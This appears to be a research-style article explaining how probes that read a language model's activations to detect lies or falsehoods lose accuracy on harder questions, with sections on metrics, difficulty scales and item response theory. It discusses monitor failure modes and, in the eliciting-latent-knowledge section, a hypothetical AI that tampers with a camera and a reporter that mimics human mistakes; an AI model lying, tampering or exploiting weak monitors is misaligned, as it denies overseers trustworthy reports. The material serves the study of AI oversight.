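# How internal honesty monitors lose reliability as questions get harder

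## What an honesty monitor reads and how its accuracy is scored

An honesty monitor is a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and scores whether a statement is true, or whether the model believes what it says. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, write falsehoods as fluently as facts, so their text alone is a poor guide to their honesty, and a monitor provides a second source of evidence. Researchers train monitors on questions whose answers people can check, although monitors are most wanted where such checks are impossible. A monitor that is right 90% of the time about capital cities may do no better than chance on a claim at the edge of science. Item response theory, which test designers use to relate a candidate's ability to a question's difficulty, offers a way to describe this loss of accuracy.

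### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell studied in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) had 32 layers and computed 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a ten-token sentence produces about 1.3 million activations.

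People can't interpret a model's activations by eye, so researchers train a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, and training it doesn't change the model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes for image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, which measure something without affecting it.

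Building a truth probe starts with statements labelled true or false. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", making half the statements true and half false, and used only facts their models had very likely learned. Azaria and Mitchell made false statements, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", by taking a value from another row of a reference table.

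Researchers then run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer and one token, usually at the end of the statement. Levinstein and Herrmann explain in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023) that information in these models flows only forward, so in "The earth is round" the activations over "The" carry no information about roundness, while those over "round" can reflect the whole claim. Marks and Tegmark tested the choice of layer and token by experiment. They ran a model on a true sentence about Toronto and a false one about Chicago, copied activations from the true run into the false run one location at a time, and recorded where this pushed the model's verdict from "false" towards "true". One group of activations with a strong effect was over the last word and the full stop. For a model with 13 billion parameters, they chose layer 15 at the full stop. Other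 researchers try several layers and keep the one that does best on held-out data, which is often near the middle of the model.

Then comes the fit. Call the recorded list of numbers x. A logistic probe has one weight for each number, collected in a list w, plus a constant b, and it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the statements labelled true and close to 0 for those labelled false. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a statement's activations lie. A simpler method skips the optimisation and sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. On larger models, Marks and Tegmark found this direction about as accurate as the fitted one. Pushing activations along it also changed the model's true/false answers more than pushing them along the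 fitted direction did in seven of eight conditions, which is some evidence that the model uses the direction and that it is not merely correlated with truth.

To score new text, one runs it through the model, reads x at the same layer and position, and computes p. If w·x + b is 1.2, p is 0.77. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that training penalises the probe, but not the model, for bad probabilities, so 0.77 describes how well the probe separates its training data rather than how confident the model is.

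Azaria and Mitchell argue that a language model has an internal signal of truth for a monitor to read because registering falsehoods helps the model predict the next words. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a text is likely to go on to call this an old misconception. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy model, trained on data in which true statements appeared with other true statements and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later came to separate true from false along a line.

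A probe learns to predict its labels, however, and properties other than truth can match them. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that "true and commonly believed" or "true and can be easily verified online", for example, would fit a typical training set just as well. Some alternatives, such as cues in the wording, are easy to rule out. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested a classifier given only the wording of the Marks and Tegmark statements, and it scored close to chance on most of the datasets. "Commonly believed" is much harder to rule out, because the statements that people can label with confidence are mostly commonly believed ones.

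### Truth, correctness and honesty

Papers on honesty monitors aim at three different targets, and the word "truth" gets used for all of them.

A statement is true or false no matter who wrote it, so a truth probe can score text the model didn't write, such as a line from a textbook. Correctness applies only to answers the model itself produced, and it is judged against a reference answer. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers to each question from a model and marked each one by matching it to the reference answer. This procedure also marked requests for clarification as incorrect, though they assert nothing false.

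Honesty is a relation between what a model says and what it believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a common definition in which lying means making a false statement while believing it to be false. Four invented cases about the product 14 × 14 show how honesty differs from the other two targets.

| The model says | The model believes | Statement | Answer | Honest? |
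|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | 196 | true | correct | yes |
| 197 | 197 | false | wrong | yes, but mistaken |
| 197 | 196 | false | wrong | no, a lie |
| 196 | 197 | true | correct | no, right by accident |

Whether the last row counts as a lie depends on the definition. Cooney and colleagues would not count it, because they require the statement to be false. It does count under the simpler definition quoted in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), by which an AI lies if "it states something it believes to be false".

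Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, gives a real example of the second row. A model wrongly answers 197 and, when asked separately whether the answer is correct, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86. Lu collected many such conflicts from four models, as well as correct answers that the model judged incorrect. A probe direction fitted only to correctness labels should score the correct answers higher. But when Lu fitted directions on mathematics and tested them on film trivia, or the reverse, the wrong answers scored higher in all eight comparisons. Lu selected cases where the model's self-judgement was confident, so the result doesn't show how common these conflicts are, but it does show that a probe trained for one target can end up tracking another.

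Some researchers want to detect something narrower than dishonesty. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes plain error and known falsehoods said without deceptive intent, such as when a model plays a part. Labels for belief or intent are much harder to get than labels for truth. Even a perfect lie detector would miss some concealment, as the AI developer Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science Blog, because it scores only assertions and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

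### Counting hits and false alarms

A monitor produces a score whatever its target, and the common measures summarise how well the scores separate the cases. In an invented test with 100 lies and 100 honest answers, a monitor gives each answer a suspicion level from 1 to 5.

| Suspicion level | Lies | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 1 |
| 4 | 30 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 5 | 40 |

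If the operator flags every answer at level 4 or above, the monitor catches 70 of the 100 lies, a recall of 70%, and wrongly flags 10 of the 100 honest answers, a false-positive rate of 10%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Here it is 80%, because the monitor correctly flags 70 lies and passes 90 honest answers out of 200 answers in total. Guessing would score 50% because there are as many lies as honest answers. When the two classes differ in size, researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so that guessing still scores 50%.

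Flagging only level 5 lowers the false-positive rate to 1% and recall to 40%. Recall at 1% false positives matters because lies may be rare in practice. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, the looser threshold flags 70 lies and 9,990 honest answers out of 100,000, while the stricter one flags 40 lies and 999 honest answers.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer, with ties counting half. The test contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one lie and one honest answer. Each of the 40 lies at level 5 ranks above 99 honest answers and ties with one, so together they contribute 40 × 99.5 = 3,980. The other levels bring the total to 8,665, and dividing by 10,000 gives an AUROC of 0.87. The same monitor on the same data scores 0.87, 80%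 or 40%, depending on the measure.

Published figures differ in the same way. On familiar trivia questions, Bhandari and colleagues' main probe for Google's small Gemma 2 model had an AUROC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 69%. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means that the monitor separates the two classes well but ranks them in reverse. Von Klinski and colleagues produced such reversals on purpose. They asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the format, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. One probe trained on simple facts scored 0.90 at separating true answers from the false claims of role-played characters such as flat-earthers, but 0.105 on the bracket test, apparently because it had largely been tracking obedience.

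A detection rate at a fixed false positive rate depends on setting the threshold correctly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive cases at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it. The correction would not have changed the AUROC, because the ranking of the cases stayed the same. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, anticipate a related problem for detectors fitted on easy examples, which is that honest answers to hard questions may also look abnormal. A threshold that flags 1% of easy honest answers could then flag many more of the hard ones.

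### Labels for easy questions, oversight for hard ones

None of these measures shows whether errors are concentrated on harder questions. A monitor with 80% accuracy could be 80% accurate throughout a test, or 95% accurate on the easier half and 65% on the harder half. The difference matters a great deal for oversight because the labels needed for scoring exist mainly for easier questions.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave this problem its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery. A predictor inside the AI forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI picks a sequence whose predicted footage people like. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, but the footage still looks fine.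 The predictor must in some sense have represented the tampering to predict this footage. The aim is therefore to train a "reporter", an added component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can supply answers only for scenarios they understand, so the natural plan is to train the reporter on those and hope that it stays honest on the rest. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would give identical answers on easy scenarios but disagree on a well-hidden theft. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor has represented, and a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would conclude. If the human labels contain mistakes, training even favours the simulator, because it copies them. The argument does not establish that training would produce a simulator. Christiano and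 colleagues were looking for methods that hold up in the worst case, and they say it is not obvious which of the two would emerge.

A truth probe is about the simplest reporter one could build, and one of the first appeared in December 2022, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Burns, Ye and colleagues trained it without labels. They showed a model each yes-no question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no", then searched for a direction in the activations that gave the two versions probabilities adding up to 1 and kept them away from one half. This reached 71.2% accuracy on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels. When misleading examples in the prompt cut one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the probe's accuracy stayed about the same.

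In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a supervised probe, a small neural network, on statements about some topics and tested it on another. Its accuracy averaged between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. That year, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt this probe and the earlier label-free method on a different language model. Five of their six supervised probes did worse than chance on statements containing "not", and the label-free method was between 50% and 57% accurate on simple sentences paired with their negations. In October 2023, Marks and Tegmark published a curated set of statements, many of them negated, partly in response to such failures.

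Mallen and colleagues then studied the 2021 problem directly in probes, training them with labels on easy questions only and testing them on harder ones. Nobody could have scored the results on questions that experts can't answer, so they used questions with known answers, training on the easiest quarter and testing on the hardest. They needed a measurable definition of difficulty, and for their addition problems they used the size of the smaller number.

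## What makes a question hard, and for whom

The size of the smaller number is a reasonable guide to how hard an addition is for a person with pencil and paper. Different additions may be hard for a language model, and a monitor reading the model's activations may fail on others still. Difficulty can differ because a human labeller has to establish whether a statement is true, the model has to answer the question, and the monitor has to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations.

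The same question can be hard for a labeller, easy for a model, and easy or hard for a monitor depending on the wording. One example is a multiple-choice question about high power impulse magnetron sputtering, a way of coating surfaces with thin films. Its dataset rates it as postgraduate level, so most labellers would struggle to check an answer. But *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which ranked questions by how well a large population of language models had answered them, placed it in the easiest tenth. The correct answer is that the technique uses short, intense pulses of plasma, which the word "impulse" hints at. A monitor might have to score two true statements about the technique, "The technique uses short pulses" and "The technique does not use a continuous current". A labeller needs the same expertise for both, but a probe trained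 only on affirmative sentences may get the first right and the second wrong, as most of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did on statements containing "not".

Negation doesn't make every monitor less reliable. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), it left the probes' AUROC unchanged, while rewordings that made statements less predictable to the model tended to lower it. How hard a question is for a monitor therefore depends on the monitor's training data as well as on the question. Automatic marking is a close analogue. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) estimates how hard each of a set of students' short answers is for 17 language models to mark, which is different from how hard the student found the question.

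### Four scales and what they need

Human test results are the most direct measure of difficulty for people. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes E2H-AMC, a set of 3,975 problems from American mathematics contests whose organisers publish the share of entrants who solved each problem. A raw share depends on who entered, so Ding and colleagues used item response theory to convert the shares into difficulty scores, allowing for lucky guesses, and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Working out how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes scores 0.13. Finding the largest number of different integers that a 16 × 16 table can hold, with at most four different integers in any row or column, scores 0.78. Three other parts of the benchmark base their scores on language models' results, so those scores measure difficulty for models.

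Such scores require answers from many people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied licensing-exam questions, each answered by more than 300 medical students. A newly written question has no score until people have answered it.

For difficulty to the monitored model, one can put the same question to it repeatedly and count the correct answers. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, sampled K answers to each question and used

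success rate = (number of correct answers) / K.

The number of attempts per question, K, was 50 for small models and 5 for a larger one that was expensive to run. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the standard error of its estimated success rate is √(0.25/K), which is 0.07 with 50 attempts and 0.22 with 5. The result also depends on what counts as success. If attempts are independent, a model that is right on 40% of single attempts has a 92% chance of at least one correct answer in five.

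Counting reasoning steps requires a worked solution but no test takers, so it is convenient for problems that researchers generate themselves. However, step counts don't reliably predict how hard a problem is for models. Kordi and colleagues compared step counts with their model-based scores using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. The correlation was 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The MATH comparison used only the hardest of that set's five levels, and this narrow range may have hidden some of the relationship.

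The fourth scale pools the results of many models. Kordi and colleagues took public leaderboard results from more than 4,000 models for each of six datasets. Refitting the difficulty scores on a random quarter of the models barely changed the order of the questions (correlations of at least 0.998), and two newer models not used in the fit also did worse on the questions rated harder. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used only eight models and defined difficulty as the share that answered wrongly. With so few models, the choice of models affects the ranking. When the eight were split into two groups of four, the two rankings correlated at 0.85 on E2H-AMC but at 0.52 on HARP, another set of contest problems.

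All four scales require a known answer or a worked solution, so none works on an unsolved question. Bao and colleagues also tested signals that need neither. They reworded each problem in seven ways that kept its meaning, such as translating it into Chinese or setting it out as a dialogue, and counted how many of the 21 possible pairs of answers agreed. On one problem about complex numbers, which six of the eight models got wrong, Qwen3-8B answered the original wording correctly. On the seven rewordings, however, it gave option E twice, option A three times and two unusable answers, so only 4 of the 21 pairs agreed. Across all problems, the inconsistency of one model's answers correlated with the error rate of the others at 0.56 on E2H-AMC and 0.53 on HARP. When only problems that the model had answered correctly were included, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.42. These correlations are strong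 enough to sort a large set of questions roughly by difficulty, but not to determine how hard a single question is.

### How weakly the scales agree

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared seven measures of hardness: school grade, expert rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and how poorly small models predicted the answer. No dataset had all seven, but measures available for the same dataset were fairly weakly correlated. Even so, the accuracy of the language model Llama 2 70B fell as questions got harder on every measure, except answer length on one dataset. Each measure seems to capture part of what makes a question hard, so a drop in accuracy along one measure doesn't show which part caused it.

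Later studies compared how hard the same questions are for people and for models. Li and colleagues and Bao and colleagues did this, as did *RIDE* (2025), which used 35 models and 2,000 mathematics questions rated on a contest standard.

| Questions | Models | Correlation between human and model difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 21 | 0.13 | Li and colleagues |
| SAT reading and writing | 21 | 0.30 | Li and colleagues |
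| Cambridge English reading | 21 | 0.31 | Li and colleagues |
| Rated mathematics questions | 35 | 0.34 | *RIDE* |
| HARP contest problems | 8 | 0.35 | Bao and colleagues |
| SAT mathematics | 21 | 0.39 | Li and colleagues |
| E2H-AMC contest problems | 8 | 0.54 | Bao and colleagues |

Some of this disagreement arises because the test is too easy for the models. At least 90% of the models solved about three quarters of the medical questions, which leaves little difference to rank those questions by. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes the same weakness in simulated test takers. When they differ too little in ability, difficulty estimates become unreliable, especially for easy questions. But there are also real mismatches on individual questions. Kordi and colleagues list a third-grade science question about someone pushing a rolling ball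 in the direction it is already moving. The question was in the hardest tenth for models, and two models with at least 70 billion parameters each missed the correct answer, that the ball speeds up.

How hard a question is for people isn't always well defined either. When Ding and colleagues asked people which of two problems was harder, many said they couldn't easily rank pairs of science or common-sense questions, though they had no trouble ranking arithmetic problems.

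### Reading difficulty from activations

Language models are poor judges of difficulty when asked. Li and colleagues had 21 models estimate how hard exam questions were for students, and the estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the real results. The models' activations contain much more information about difficulty, at least for a probe trained on difficulty labels.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict a problem's difficulty score from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. They used five-fold cross-validation on 500 problems from each dataset. The best probes reached a correlation of 0.88 on E2H-AMC and 0.81 on programming-contest problems, where the scores are based on human results, but only 0.58 on GSM8K, where the scores come from language models.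 These figures are slightly inflated because they are the best from many layers and token positions. The datasets also contain different problems, so the source of the scores may not fully explain the lower correlation on GSM8K.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues removed the second difficulty by predicting both kinds of score for the same E2H-AMC problems. They used two mathematics models from the Qwen family and GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with three settings for how long it reasons. As a baseline, they trained a predictor only on the words in each problem.

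| Predicted score | Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | GPT-OSS, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty | Words only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate | Linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate | Words only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

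Probes predict human difficulty more accurately than the model's success rate in every column. But vocabulary alone predicts human difficulty at 0.72 or better. Probes improve on a vocabulary baseline by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's success rate, so the higher figures for human difficulty may come largely from the topics and phrasing of contest problems. The success rates for GPT-OSS are also noisy because they rest on five attempts each, but probes reached only 0.64 for the Qwen models, whose success rates rest on 50 attempts.

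As GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, the correlation between the probe's estimate of model difficulty and the human difficulty scores fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. The model also wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems that people find hard, even those well within its ability. At every setting, the probe's estimate predicted the model's failures better than the human scores did. Lugoloobi and Russell saw a similar divergence between human and model difficulty when they trained a small model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Probes for human difficulty improved during training, while probes for model-derived difficulty got worse.

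Christiano and colleagues worried that a reporter trained to answer questions from a model's activations might become a "human simulator", giving the answers a person would give. To copy people's mistakes, it would need some idea of where people go wrong. Activations that contain a good estimate of how hard people find a question supply part of that information, though no one has shown that an honesty monitor uses it.

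### The circularity trap

If we define a statement's difficulty by how many monitors get it wrong, any plot of their accuracy against difficulty will slope downwards, whether or not monitors are less reliable on harder questions.

Suppose five probes judge the same 1,000 statements. Each is right 70% of the time and errs purely at random, so no statement is harder than any other. All five will be right on about 168 statements, four on 360, three on 309, two on 132, and one or none on 31. Grouping the statements by number of errors makes the probes' accuracy appear to fall from 100% in the "easiest" group to under 20% in the "hardest". A sixth probe of the same kind would score about 70% in every group.

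The remedy is to keep the monitor under test out of the difficulty estimate. When Bao and colleagues examined one language model's signals, they computed difficulty only from the other models' errors. This may not be enough for monitors, because probes trained on the same statements and the same model's activations are likely to share mistakes, so the errors of four probes can predict those of the fifth. That would show which statements this family of probes gets wrong, but not that the probes fail on questions that people, or the model, find hard.

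When a monitor's task is to spot wrong answers, its accuracy also depends on how often the monitored model is right. A monitor that flags every answer is 90% accurate on questions the model gets right 10% of the time, but only 10% accurate on questions it gets right 90% of the time, so this useless monitor appears to improve as questions get harder. Computing balanced accuracy or AUROC separately within each band of difficulty avoids this problem. Neither measure is defined where the model always succeeds or always fails, because all the answers then belong to one class.

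### Choosing a scale for an oversight question

Human difficulty is the right measure for testing how far a monitor stays accurate beyond the point where people can check it, because human difficulty determines where trustworthy labels run out. E2H-AMC scores or exam results suit this purpose best. Any scale that uses neither monitor's verdicts works for comparing two monitors, and pooled results from other models are the cheapest way to rank thousands of items. Step counts suit controlled experiments in which a researcher wants to lengthen a problem and change little else. When a new question has no answer key, inconsistent answers to reworded versions give at least a rough warning of difficulty.

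Explaining why a monitor fails also requires knowing how often the model itself answers correctly. If the monitor's accuracy drops on the hardest contest problems, the probe may have stopped working on unfamiliar material, which a better probe could fix. Or the model may not have known the answers, in which case there was no knowledge for any probe to detect.

Scoring the same questions on both scales also identifies the ones that matter most for oversight, which are hard for people and easy for the model. This group can be large. In the medical data of Li and colleagues, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. A test that counts questions as hard only when the model fails them leaves this whole group out.

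## Item response theory with monitors as the test takers

Once items have difficulty scores that do not depend on the monitor being tested, we can measure how the monitor's accuracy falls as difficulty increases. Item response theory gives a formula for the probability that a particular test taker gets a particular item right. Here the test takers are monitors, the items are labelled statements or answers, and a response is correct when the monitor's verdict matches the label. No published study appears to have fitted such a model to honesty probes. The available measurements come from detectors of machine-written text, from language models and from people, and the worked examples with probes are invented.

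### From the Rasch model to a chance floor

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each monitor one number, its ability θ, and each item one number, its difficulty b:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

P depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When they are equal, P is 0.5, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct response by e, about 2.7. Jeckeln, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory*, give an example from a test with photographs of faces. A person of average ability (θ = 0) has a 94% chance of answering correctly on an item of difficulty −2.72 and a 30% chance on one of difficulty 0.86.

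The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong from weak test takers equally sharply. Real items differ in this, so the two-parameter model multiplies the gap by a discrimination, a:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)).

When the discrimination a is large, accuracy drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a narrow range of difficulty, and when a is near 0, accuracy hardly changes. In *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias*, Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to 539 classroom poll questions. The median discrimination was 0.65, and 22% of the questions were below 0.30, so they barely separated stronger students from weaker ones.

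Both formulas approach zero as items get harder. That makes little sense for a true/false verdict, since a coin would be right half the time. The three-parameter model therefore adds a chance floor, c:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

On one reading of the formula, the monitor finds usable evidence with probability σ(a(θ − b)) and otherwise guesses, and the guess is right with probability c. For a balanced set of true and false items, c is 0.5. The table compares the three models for a monitor with θ = 1.

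| Difficulty b | Rasch | Adding a = 1.5 | Adding c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

With the floor at 50%, a monitor's ability is the difficulty at which it is 75% accurate, halfway between guessing and perfection. Accuracy falls by 16 points between b = 1 and b = 2 but by only 7 between b = 2 and b = 3, because by b = 2 it is already near the floor.

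Guessing also makes each response less informative about θ, since a correct verdict may be luck. Without a floor, the Fisher information in one response, which measures how much it narrows down the estimate of θ, is a²σ(1 − σ), where σ stands for σ(a(θ − b)). A floor of 0.5 multiplies this by σ/(1 + σ), which is one third at b = θ and about 0.15 at b = 2 in the example. To estimate θ for a true/false monitor, an evaluator therefore needs roughly three times as many items near its ability as the two-parameter formula implies, and very hard items add almost no information.

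Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, object to adding either a discrimination or a guessing parameter. Once items differ in discrimination, test takers can disagree about which item is harder. If item A has a = 0.5 and b = 0, and item B has a = 2 and b = 0.5, a monitor with θ = −1 has a higher probability of a correct answer on A (0.38 against 0.05), while one with θ = 2 has a higher probability on B (0.95 against 0.73). Bradley and Massof also consider the guessing parameter ad hoc, because nothing in the formula describes how a test taker chooses between options. They start instead from signal detection theory, in which each option produces an internal response of some strength, the test taker picks the strongest, and θ − b sets how far the correct option stands out on average. With two options, a test taker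 with θ = b then performs at chance, and the Rasch model is a good approximation.

Under the floor model, a monitor's evidence fades as items get harder, and its accuracy levels off at 0.5. Under Bradley and Massof's model, accuracy drops below 0.5 on items beyond the monitor's ability, which means the evidence points to the wrong answer. Fading evidence, which the 0.5 floor represents, is the more natural starting assumption, although some monitors do score below chance.

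### Fitting many monitors, or one

A full fit starts from a table with a row for each monitor, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a correct or incorrect verdict. For any set of abilities, difficulties and discriminations, the formula assigns a probability to every cell. Software searches for the values that make the observed table most probable, usually assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution.

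The table doesn't completely determine the numbers. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every discrimination. By convention, software fixes the scale by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the average monitor in the fit, and the same probe would get a different number if it were fitted with different monitors.

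Filling in the table also requires a label for every item, because without one a verdict cannot be marked correct or incorrect. Li, Bao and colleagues point this out in *FIBER* (2026), a study of text detectors.

A single probe is one test taker, so it fills only one row of the response matrix. With one response per item, the best fit assigns a difficulty of minus infinity to every item the probe got right and plus infinity to every other item, which only restates the data. A full fit needs many rows, which researchers could produce with little compute by training probes on different layers and host models, with different training sets and methods.

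But probes made this way often make the same mistakes. Suppose 30 probes read neighbouring layers of one model, and their errors still correlate at 0.5 after allowing for difficulty. An item's error rate across them is then about as uncertain as if it came from 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or roughly two, independent probes. Using different host models should make the errors more independent, but an item may then come out as hard because several hosts haven't learned the fact, and θ describes a probe and its host together.

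With a single probe, it is practical to take b from an outside scale, such as exam results, fix c at 0.5, and estimate only θ and a. For a thousand labelled items, this leaves two parameters to estimate instead of more than two thousand. In this version, a is a property of the monitor and describes how abruptly it fails as questions get harder. Fixing c is safer than estimating it, because an easy test contains few responses near the floor. Nearly all of Sharma and colleagues' questions had two options, yet adding a guessing parameter hardly improved their fit, probably because most of the questions were easy for the students.

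*BRIDGE* (2026) gives some support for outside scales of difficulty. It fitted a two-parameter model to language models' results on several benchmarks and found that a task's fitted difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of the time people need for it. Individual tasks can still fall far from that line, and human and model difficulty correlate much more weakly on exam questions.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, already fits a separate curve to each test taker in this way. Its test takers are language models working on about 230 tasks, and the difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the time a person would take. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses the two-parameter model with a slope for each language model and no chance floor. θ is the logarithm of the language model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds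 half the time.

Some problems METR encountered would also affect probes. Under a logistic curve, failure on a very easy item is almost impossible, so a few such failures flatten the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the estimated 80% horizon almost doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered record was strictly better. A few mislabelled easy statements could distort a probe's curve in the same way. METR also found that one slope shared by all models predicted results on left-out groups of tasks better than separate slopes did. An evaluator with few items per probe may likewise do better to use a slope, *a*, estimated from similar probes.

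Noise in the difficulty scores is harder to deal with. METR estimated that 80% of individual human timings were within a factor of about three of a task's true length. A probe gives the same verdict each time it reads the same activations, so for a single probe, P is the share of items at a given score that it gets right, and those items vary in true difficulty. A discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates success on a task of typical difficulty for its length from average success over all tasks of that length. In one analysis of a recent model, the task length for 80% success was about 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty, but 5 minutes when averaged over all tasks. If true difficulties in the worked example scatter around their outside scores with a standard deviation of 1, average accuracy is about 0.95 at b = −1 and 0.55 at b = 3, instead of 0.98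 and 0.52. The monitor's accuracy therefore appears to fall more gradually than it does on any one kind of item.

### Fourteen text detectors as test takers

The closest published application is to detectors that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Like honesty monitors, most need a threshold to turn scores into verdicts. In *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 14 detectors on 32,000 texts. Half were human-written scientific abstracts, stories, news articles and Yelp reviews. For the other half, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B each continued the first 30 words of human texts. Eleven detectors relied on statistics such as how predictable each word is to a language model, and three were classifiers trained on labelled text.

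For each detector with continuous scores, Zhao and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. They chose it using the same texts on which they measured accuracy, which slightly inflates the accuracy figures. Even so, accuracy ranged only from 50.5% to 65.6%. AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.74.

They then fitted a multidimensional two-parameter model,

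P(correct) = σ(α · (θ − β)),

in which each detector has several abilities θ, and each text has a discrimination α and a difficulty β for every dimension. The dot multiplies the entries pair by pair and adds them up, so a surplus of one ability can make up for a shortage of another. Cross-validation over 2, 3, 5, 10 and 15 dimensions led to a choice of five. The model has no chance floor, although a coin would be right half the time.

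With five dimensions, each text has ten parameters but only 14 responses to estimate them from, one per test taker, so the result depends heavily on the prior distributions that Zhao and colleagues assumed. The difficulties are also not unique, because a text with zero discrimination on one dimension can have any difficulty there without changing a prediction. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the values of β as relative positions within the fit.

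Every detector had its largest ability on the third dimension. Ability on this dimension tracked the F1 score (rank correlation 0.87), which combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-written with the share of machine-written texts that are flagged. The dimension does not seem to measure general detection skill, because DetectGPT had the lowest ability on it despite having the best AUROC, 0.742. A weaker dimension, the fifth, separated the statistical detectors from the trained classifiers and correlated with accuracy at 0.82.

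F1 favors detectors that flag many texts. On a balanced test, labeling every text machine-written gives an F1 of 0.667, higher than DetectGPT's 0.626. Because the classes are equal in size, each detector's published accuracy and F1 together imply the share of texts it flagged.

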